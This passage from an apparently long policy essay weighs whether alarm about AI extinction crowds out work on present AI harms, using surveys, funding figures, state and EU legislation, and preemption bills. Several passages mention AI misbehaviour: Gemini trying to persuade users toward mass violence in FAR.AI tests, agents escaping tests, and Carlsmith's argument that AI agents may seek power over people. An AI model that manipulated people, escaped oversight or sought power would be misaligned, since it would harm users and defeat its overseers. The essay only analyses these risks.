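Participants read only five headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of them would do. A participant who has just read about extinction can also still give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to leave something out. The experiments are therefore good evidence about readers, but not about newsrooms, funders or legislatures.

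Psychologists have studied the more general idea that a new fear pushes out an old one, which they call the "finite pool of worry". COVID-19 was a natural test. It made climate change less prominent in the news in 2020, but surveys of British people before and during the first wave found little decline in their concern about the climate, so worry seems less limited than news coverage.

### When people and editors have to choose

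In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied what newsrooms chose to cover. They collected English-language online articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they identified 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into several.

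Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, 20.2% covered discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0% covered failures of AI safety. The share covering safety failures was highest in Israel, at 21.4%. This category also includes ordinary malfunctions, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily get around, so stories about extinction must make up less than a fifth of the American articles.

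This is evidence that extinction never dominated the news about AI. However, each figure is an average over almost three years, so it can't show whether stories about discrimination became rarer in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines. Allaham and colleagues also retrieved only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, and their sample probably leaves out some of the newspapers that politicians read most.

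Google searches are better evidence about timing. After the warnings of spring 2023, people searched more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright, and less for autonomous weapons. Once the general growth of interest in AI is accounted for, weeks with more searches for existential risk had somewhat fewer for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias. Most other topics showed no clear link. This is weak evidence, since some other event may have affected both kinds of search, but it shows little sign of a general loss of interest in present harms.

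*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through late 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero despite years of warnings about extinction, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also had people choose between messages about AI instead of rating them. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, from a set of 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential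 risk fourth.

The finding is more credible because it must have been unwelcome. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules on AI, and the paper treats extinction as a serious possibility. Yet it advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If they follow that advice, people who fear a catastrophe will spend their money publicising present harms.

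A subject can take up ministers' time even when the public cares little about it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters don't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for governments' attention than for the public's. One clear example is the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned existential risk, and only one covered matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies could deal better with present harms. That emphasis didn't last, and later summits, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, gave far more room to investment and the uses of AI.

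Public opinion has moved since the message test. In September 2026, after a series of warnings from people in the industry, about two-thirds of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain at about the same time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another American poll from that month, found that people still worried about jobs, were hopeful about scientific advances, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people evidently hold both fears at once, as one would expect from the experiments.

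### What AI researchers worry about

Critics of the extinction debate often say that a few famous scientists dominate it and that ordinary researchers have other concerns. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written recent papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

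Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on the risks that already worry the public rather than speculate about future ones.

The 3% figure supports the claim about famous scientists better than it supports that advice. The answers were so varied that almost any single worry looks marginal. Bias, the central concern of many critics, got only 4.5%, and privacy got 4.0%. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control separately, at another 4.0%, and some people who wrote about malicious use may have had catastrophic attacks in mind.

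An older survey seems to contradict this one. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the London survey used weaker methods. It says 4% of those invited took part, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey, which paid respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. They object that asking experts for the probability of extinction implies that experts can predict it, and hides how uncertain and divided experts are.

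People who care about extinction may have been more likely to answer the 2023 survey. AI Impacts checked for this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%.

The two results are compatible because one survey was about how likely a catastrophe is and the other was about what worries people most. Someone can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something else. So by mid-2024, many researchers took the risk seriously, but it was the main concern of only a few.

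That may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher could favour a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation, so this result can't be compared directly with the 3%.

### Where the money goes

Philanthropy pays for much of the independent work on both kinds of harm. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, made five grants worth about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

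The largest recent commitment to addressing AI's present-day harms came from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla. In October 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people in areas such as jobs, education and democracy.

Governments pay for public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. Companies pay for nearly everything else.

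| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | Testing and governing frontier AI | $1.16 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical safety research | $40 million, in one call for proposals in 2025 |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on work, education, democracy and other areas | $500 million over five years, pledged in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and research on serious risks | About £66 million a year as of 2025 |
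| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI | Roughly $400 billion in 2025 |

The table doesn't show which cause has more philanthropic money, because Coefficient Giving's call is only one of its programmes and the Humanity AI figure is a pledge. But it shows that both causes have little money compared with the industry. At their 2025 rate, the four companies take about half a day to spend as much as Humanity AI has pledged over five years.

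Even complete spending totals would not be enough to calculate the displacement share, because it depends on what donors would otherwise have spent on present harms. Suppose donors increase their spending on catastrophic risk from nothing to $100 million a year, while spending on present harms grows from $50 million to $60 million. If spending on present harms would have reached $60 million anyway, the displacement share is zero. If it would have reached $100 million, then $40 million of the $100 million spent on catastrophic risk came from present harms, and the share is 0.4. The recorded spending is the same in both cases. Alarm about catastrophe may even have drawn new donors to AI, without whom spending on present harms would have stayed at $50 million.

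Money for work on AI's present harms has grown alongside the alarm about extinction, which rules out the crudest version of the argument, that such money dries up. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the same group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. The foundation also increased its yearly support for DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and the Humanity AI pledge two years later was more than twice as large. These figures don't show how much funding there would have been without the alarm about extinction.

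A better way to estimate the displacement share is to ask what donors would otherwise have done with the money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the funding of work on extreme AI risk to a small group of private donors with ties to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future. Effective altruism, which tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good, became a major influence in the 2010s. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a related movement with different concerns. If a donor from effective altruism lost interest in AI risk, the money would probably go to preventing pandemics or malaria rather than to fighting biased hiring software. This suggests a small displacement share for the money that built the field. The share may be larger at a general foundation with a single AI budget, but only the minutes of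 its meetings would show how often it funds one cause at the expense of the other.

Some grants also help with both current harms and speculative risks. The largest of Founders Pledge's five grants, $500,000, went to the non-profit FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge justifies the new grant partly by the danger that much more capable systems could manipulate people, but the earlier work improved the safety of a product already in use.

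Company spending is the hardest to classify. An AI company's spending on safety staff probably takes little from work on present harms elsewhere, but it might take something from such work inside the company if the same managers decide how many people work on bias and how many on loss of control. Companies rarely publish how they divide staff between the two. We could learn more about displacement from yearly figures for each than from any total in the table.

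### An institute that dropped bias

The UK AI Security Institute may be the clearest documented case of displacement. The British government set it up in 2023, first as a taskforce with an initial £100 million and then as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government gave it its current name and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

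On its face, this is what critics had warned of. A public body with a limited budget stopped working on a documented harm, which falls hardest on people with little political power, and kept working on more speculative ones. Budget totals would not have shown this shift, because the institute could make it without any change in its funding.

Two facts weaken the case. First, the government also announced that the institute would have a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on problems that include AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it listed fraud among the risks to study. These are present harms, so the institute dropped work on one kind of present harm and took on more work on others. The new priorities had crime and national security in common, and whether a harm was speculative or proven had little to do with the choice. Second, the institute had concentrated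 on dangerous capabilities from the start. If only a few of its staff had ever studied bias, the announcement moved few people to other work, though it did let the rest of government know that bias was no longer part of the institute's job.

The government could show how much work was displaced by publishing how many staff worked on bias before and after February 2025, and whether another body took over that work. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators still have legal powers over discrimination and personal data, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models. If no other body took over, tests for bias in the most capable models were lost.

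The institute's own budget is not safe either. Founders Pledge wrote in 2026 that political support for the institute had weakened, and gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend it. Work on catastrophic risk competes for public money with roads and hospitals as well as with work on AI bias.

### Two research communities

Researchers who study AI's dangers tend to belong to one of two fields. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups, while AI safety deals mainly with making systems reliable and keeping them under control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model,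 in that order, to select 6,442 papers on either subject. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 were only about ethics, and 609 combined the two.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field, compared with about 50% if specialists in the two fields had chosen partners at random. Very few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. That is only slightly higher than the 52.9% they found after shuffling the field labels at random, since most networks depend on a few well-connected people.

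The same data show more mixing than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics. The reported percentages for safety, ethics and the two combined are exactly consistent with one another if the calculation excludes these authors. In that case, the 83.1% describes only the specialists, who are slightly less than half of the group.

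Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One author then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and recorded the risks and remedies in each.

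The differences are much as one would expect. Words such as "injustice", "recourse" and "facial recognition" belong almost entirely to ethics, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" to safety. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their studies, which safety researchers hardly ever do. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain
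- mistakes in specifying what a system should do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when conditions change
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers usually study these problems for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want a bank's software to explain its decision to a rejected borrower, while a safety researcher wants to understand a model's inner workings before it does something dangerous. They could still use some of the same tools.

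The list also shows that much safety research isn't about speculative risks. The largest group of safety papers dealt with errors in how engineers design and evaluate systems, and a great deal of the rest concerned models that fail on unfamiliar data. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise a bicycle in the snow, for example, is a safety problem but not a hypothetical one. Counting every safety researcher as taken away from work on present harms would therefore overestimate the diversion.

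The gap between the fields does not prove diversion, because it shows only who works with whom and diversion depends on what people would otherwise have done. Two fields could share no authors and both grow quickly because new students joined them. Diversion can also make fields look less separate. If a specialist in biased lending switches to studying loss of control and keeps writing papers with old colleagues, the switch is a clear case of diversion, yet those papers add a link between ethics and safety.

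Two findings are mild evidence against large-scale diversion. Roytburg and Miller's collection contains almost equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, so ethics research has not dwindled, although two of the 12 conferences are devoted to ethics and the collection leaves out the preprints and company reports in which much safety research appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of the two fields has grown more alike over time, and that safety papers have moved towards ethics more than the reverse. If speculative risks were drawing ethics researchers away from their subject, one would expect the opposite. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, however, that AI writing tools, which make prose more alike, may explain part of the recent convergence.

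Neither paper examines funding, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name as a possible main cause of hostility between the fields. Following individual careers would give better evidence of whether researchers have been diverted. Roytburg and Miller's data include the year of each paper, so somebody could count how many authors moved from ethics to safety and how many moved the other way. The count would still leave out students who would have studied discrimination if they had not joined a safety fellowship first, and the only way to find them may be to ask fellowship applicants what else they had considered.

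## Whether laws on catastrophic risk displace laws on present harms

Legislatures are a good place to test the distraction argument because their time is limited and their laws are public. If the argument holds for lawmaking, legislatures that pass laws on catastrophic risk should pass fewer laws on present harms or weaken the ones they have.

### What American states have enacted

American states enacted 144 of 1,208 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. MultiState.ai tracks legislation for clients and counts anything related to AI, including laws on driverless cars and facial recognition.

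| Kind of law | Enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 |
| Safety of frontier models | 2 |
| Other duties on private companies that build or use AI | 26 |
| Government's own use of AI | 22 |
| No duties, such as setting up a study group | 27 |

An earlier count, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), lists the 26 laws enacted by then that put duties on private companies, including California's frontier law but not yet New York's. Nine covered chatbots, five covered other uses of AI in health care, and none was specifically about hiring.

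The first half of 2026 brought more laws on chatbots and health. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 109 new AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, which only two states had regulated in 2025, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state about to add a frontier safety law. The technology policy centre that Brennen directs at New York University counts AI laws more broadly than MultiState.ai does, and found 159 in all of 2025.

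The pattern is similar over a longer period. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 82 on deepfakes and 24 on automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance.

Frontier laws are therefore a tiny share of the total, but they may have taken a larger share of legislators' time. A ban on sexual deepfakes may pass with hardly any debate, whereas California enacted its frontier law only on the second attempt, after a veto. Committee hours would be a better measure of the time spent than the number of laws.

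California and New York, which both passed frontier AI laws, have also regulated present harms. In 2025, the year of its frontier law, California also regulated companion chatbots, chatbots that pose as health professionals, pricing algorithms and services that support deepfake pornography. New York passed laws on companion chatbots and on software that landlords use to coordinate rents. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another batch that California's legislature passed in 2026. One of those bills, which still needed the governor's signature in mid-September, would forbid employers to discipline or fire anyone based solely on an automated decision.

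This is the opposite of what displacement predicts, but it's weak evidence. Legislatures that are keen to regulate technology will pass more laws of both kinds, and California might have passed more protections against present harms without its frontier law. States with the least legislative time would be a harder test, but Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota, which hold no regular session in even-numbered years, have no frontier laws.

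Many critics of extinction talk most want broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. States considered dozens of these laws in 2025, and every one failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues. Competition with frontier bills can't explain most of these failures, since only two states passed a frontier law that year. Virginia's legislature did pass a discrimination bill, but the governor vetoed it. Brennen and colleagues attribute the general retreat partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes.

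### Europe delays its rules on high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act looks like a better example of displacement. The Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July, and that it took effect three days later.

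The amendment postponed the duties for AI used in employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives these dates from the adopted text. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, still received its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, as ComplexDiscovery had expected after the EU's member governments approved the change. Job applicants wait 16 months longer for protection, while oversight of the most capable models goes ahead.

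But the documented reasons for the delay have little to do with catastrophic risk. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to reduce business costs and improve innovation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* also reports concern that companies lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The high-risk rules affect many employers, banks and schools, whereas only a few companies build the leading models, so the high-risk rules would probably have drawn strong complaints about cost even if the Act had never mentioned general-purpose models.

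Concern about catastrophic risk could still have contributed to the delay in the guidelines for hiring software, if the Commission assigned its few technical experts to general-purpose models first. Staffing records from 2024 to 2026 would show whether it did. Even if it did, not all the work on general-purpose models would count as work on catastrophic risk, because the Act's duties on those models also cover matters such as copyright.

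The same amendment strengthened some protections against present harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It also gives organisations a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, though for now fewer of them are legally required to look for it. The UK AI Security Institute similarly dropped its work on bias and expanded its work against child abuse images. In both the EU and the UK, protection shifted from one present harm, discrimination, towards another, sexual abuse.

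### Colorado retreats from its AI Act

Colorado passed the broadest American law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It gave developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) a duty of care to reduce the risk of discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the impact of systems that help make important decisions about people.

According to Hayden, Governor Jared Polis asked legislators in a 2025 special session to rework the law before it took effect, so that the state would not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies", and said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators couldn't agree on a compromise, so they postponed the law until 30 June 2026. The governor then proposed a framework to replace it, according to DU-CAID. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement, according to the tracker *AI State Legislation*. Legislators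 eventually narrowed the law significantly, which Brennen sees as the clearest sign of a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Catastrophic risk hardly appears in this history. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so Colorado has none. When the 2026 session opened, DU-CAID found nine core AI bills, on health care, conversational AI, algorithmic pricing, data centres and young people's use of social media. If other bills took time from the discrimination law, most of them were about other present harms.

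The governor's stated worry was the burden on new technology. The federal government also opposed state AI regulation, including laws on catastrophic risk. Hayden notes that the Trump administration defended its plan to override state laws by calling both Colorado's AI Act and New York's frontier law "woke".

### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

In Congress, by contrast, a law on catastrophic risk could directly weaken other protections. Several bills proposed in 2026 would both impose federal duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws. A legislator who cares mainly about catastrophe might accept such a bill even if it removed protections against present harms.

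The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but could still regulate its use.

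According to a document from Trahan's office, the federal rules would absorb the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. California would also lose a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. These two laws have more to do with present harms, such as copyright violations and deception, than with catastrophe.

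Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates, but its headline overstates what the draft bill would do. Laws on deepfakes, insurers' decisions and companion chatbot disclosures would mostly survive because they regulate use rather than development. Laws that set design requirements for developers are less certain to survive. In July, California was considering a bill that would require companies to assess companion chatbots for risks before deployment, and a court might have to decide whether such a rule regulates development.

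The preemption would leave a gap for small developers, because it would cover laws on the development of any AI model, while the main federal duties would apply only to the largest developers. If a start-up trained a modest model to rank job applicants, the state could regulate the employers who use it, but perhaps could not require the start-up to test it for bias during training. The federal duties would not apply to the start-up either. Limiting the preemption to developers who have federal duties would close the gap.

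Groups that worry about catastrophic risk opposed this exchange too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group focused on AI safety, called preemption a "generational mistake". These groups would probably have accepted the exchange if they saw present harms as a rival cause.

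The push for preemption also began before any state had a frontier law. In May 2025, House Republicans tried to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. California enacted the first frontier law that September. Brennen and colleagues think the attempted ban encouraged Democratic states to pass strong AI laws, including New York's on frontier models, so the attempt to deregulate seems to have led to some catastrophic-risk law. Fear of frontier bills may have been one motive for the ban, since California's legislature had passed one, SB 1047, the year before. But the industry's main argument is more general. On 1 December, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, was still calling for "a consistent national approach", and it complained about inconsistent laws on chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas as well as frontier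 models.

Hayden finds less of a patchwork than that suggests. Only 33 of the 276 laws he collected placed specific duties on developers or deployers, and those 33 came from 12 states.

Federal pressure may already have affected present-harm laws without any catastrophic-risk bill passing. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order exempted child safety and data centres from its plans to preempt state laws. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and much of the new legislation concerned the exempted subjects. Brennen cautions that both subjects would probably have been popular anyway, and that the states that held back do not obviously differ from the others.

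The later federal proposals differ in how much authority they would take from the states. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July, would leave regulation of deployment to the states. A Senate draft could go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. They had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the override would cover state laws on how AI is used. If it did, the bill would be the strongest example yet of catastrophic-risk law displacing laws on present harms.

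The Senate talks also produced an example of displacement in the opposite direction. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, cancelled a session to amend and vote on legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety instead. Politicians sometimes cancel such sessions because they lack the votes, so his explanation may be incomplete. By the end of November, Congress had passed none of the three proposals, and any still pending when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

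### Measures that serve both aims

Lawmakers face less of a trade-off between present harms and catastrophic risks when one rule helps with both. Ethics and safety researchers share several concerns, such as secrecy about training data, and laws can address many of them together.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Show how often chatbots encourage self-harm | Reveal agents that escape from tests |
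| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report that a company buried evidence of bias | Lets staff report that a company hid a loss of control |
| Independent audits | Check whether a system treats groups fairly | Check whether safeguards against weapons help work |
| Disclosure of training data | Helps to find copyrighted or abusive material | Helps to find dangerous biological data |

Incident reporting and audits help with both catastrophic risks and present harms only if lawmakers write the requirements broadly. A reporting law that covers only catastrophes and near-catastrophes will produce no reports about self-harm, and an auditor required to assess only weapons risks has no reason to test for bias. Broadening a definition takes much less legislative time than passing a second bill, but it makes the law more expensive to follow and gives opponents another reason to resist it.

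Whistleblower protection may be the easiest provision to pass. Connecticut's legislature adopted it from the California and New York model in 2026 but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. It needs few inspectors because employees notice the problems. But employees can report only what they know, so it works poorly when nobody in the company has run the relevant test.

A less famous California law of 2025, AB 316, also serves both aims. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A person hurt by a chatbot's advice could rely on the law, and so could a company whose servers were attacked by a runaway AI agent. The law has no compute threshold and needs no new agency, but it depends on victims suing, which they can't always do.

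### Where the two aims conflict

Some measures against catastrophic risk do little for present harms, or make them worse.

A frontier law with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations will not cover the small models that can produce sexual deepfakes or reject job applicants. This gap is harmless if the state has other laws for those models, as California does. The gap becomes a problem when politicians treat the frontier law as the whole of AI regulation, or when a federal bill removes state rules on models that its own duties don't cover. Lowering the threshold to cover every harmful model would be a poor solution, because companies that make hiring software would then have to file paperwork designed for the risks of pandemics and runaway agents.

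Limits on open release create a harder conflict. They stop criminals from removing a model's safeguards and running it privately, but Richards and colleagues warn that they can also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Both open release and limits on it can therefore cause present harms. Open image models help artists and researchers but also let people make sexual deepfakes without any filter. A limit that applies only when tests show a serious danger would do less damage than a general ban on open models, but it would still give more power to the companies that keep their weights private.

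Technical staff may be the scarcest resource. A government can pass a second law more easily than it can hire a second team of engineers who understand large models. If a state attorney general's engineers have to read frontier developers' safety plans, they have less time to investigate lending software, even though no legislator voted to cut that work. A fee on developers would pay for more engineers, but recruiting or training them could take years.

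Illinois's audits put less strain on public staff because developers must hire outside auditors, but those auditors may come from the same small group of experts that banks and hospitals need. A legislature that wants to avoid displacement should state how many people will enforce a frontier law and where they will come from. Unless it does, critics are right to suspect that the staff will be moved from existing work.

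### When present harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms can lead to catastrophic ones. The paper distinguishes decisive risks, which are sudden disasters such as a superhuman AI system seizing control, from accumulative risks. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that interact and weaken society, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

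Deepfakes and scams might teach people to distrust every video and phone call. Surveillance might frighten journalists and opposition parties, and job losses might leave many people angry and poor. If a pandemic or a major cyberattack then struck, governments might be unable to persuade people to follow instructions, or to cooperate with one another. California's definition of a catastrophic risk excludes damage that builds up in this way.

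If Kasirzadeh is right, laws against deepfakes and fraud also reduce existential risk, much as Müller and Spielkamp suggest that protecting rights does.

The main objection is that societies repair damage. People learn to check suspicious calls, courts punish fraud, and states passed 67 deepfake laws in one year. Harm threatens a collapse only if it builds up faster than people can repair it.

In a simple model of the disagreement, AI adds *h* units of damage to society each year, and society repairs a fraction *r* of the damage left from the year before. Starting from zero, total damage rises towards *h*/*r* and levels off. If *h* is 10 and *r* is 25%, it never exceeds 40. If collapse requires 100 units, this society never collapses, even though AI harms people every year.

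Suppose the harms also damage the institutions that repair them, such as courts, newspapers and elections, so that *r* is only 8%. Damage then rises towards 125 and passes 100 in the twentieth year, although the yearly harm is the same in both cases. Accumulative risk therefore depends less on the number of present harms than on whether they weaken a society's ability to recover.

Nobody has measured *r*, and the real process is far messier than the model. Still, the model suggests that different present harms deserve different weights in an argument about catastrophe. AI that helps a government silence its critics could greatly weaken a society's ability to correct its mistakes, while software that overcharges shoppers probably has little effect on that ability. The model also gives a reason to oppose long preemption, because passing new laws is one of the main ways American states repair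 damage. A three-year limit on one kind of law might do little harm, but the ten-year ban on all state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have lowered *r* for a decade.

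## When a risk is too speculative to justify a law

The claim that present harms could add up to a collapse is speculative, but critics of frontier AI laws usually call only sudden disasters speculative. They often treat that label as enough to settle the argument. But people use the word in different senses, and a risk can be speculative in one sense and well established in another.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

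Someone who calls a risk speculative may mean that:

- nobody has observed the harm
- experts don't agree on how likely it is
- it depends on a long chain of assumptions
- no test could show whether the claim is true

These meanings come apart when we apply them to four dangers.

| Danger | Observed? | Agreed probability? | Chain of assumptions | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between two countries | No | No | Short: the weapons exist, and someone has to order their use | The weapons, but not the decision to use them |
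| New pandemic | Many times | Roughly, from past outbreaks | Short | Mostly |
| AI-aided biological attack with mass casualties | No known case | No | Medium: the AI's help must make the difference, and the attacker still needs materials and skill | Partly, through harmless substitute tasks |
| Loss of control over AI | Only small failures | No | Long | Some of the steps |

No two countries have ever attacked each other with nuclear weapons, and there is no agreed probability that they will. Yet few people think governments should have waited for such a war before negotiating arms treaties. So the lack of a precedent or an agreed probability isn't enough to rule out a law.

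It is also hard to sort risks by whether anyone has observed them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* divides AI risks into "observable" ones, which it argues governments should address now, and "speculative" ones. It counts job losses as observable, with more than 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure is a forecast and therefore speculative. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies did find fewer jobs for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, which may be an observable harm.

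Loss of control differs most from the other dangers in how many things have to go wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out a well-known version of the argument by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith. It holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals we want will be much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to use.
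4. Some of the badly built agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A person who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the steps before it, should put the whole six-step chain at about 26%. Someone who gives each step 50% should put it below 2%. Small disagreements about each step therefore become a large disagreement about the conclusion. However, the chain describes only one route to disaster, and any other route would add to the total risk. Some steps also look less speculative than they used to. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so it's hard to doubt that they have incentives to build it.

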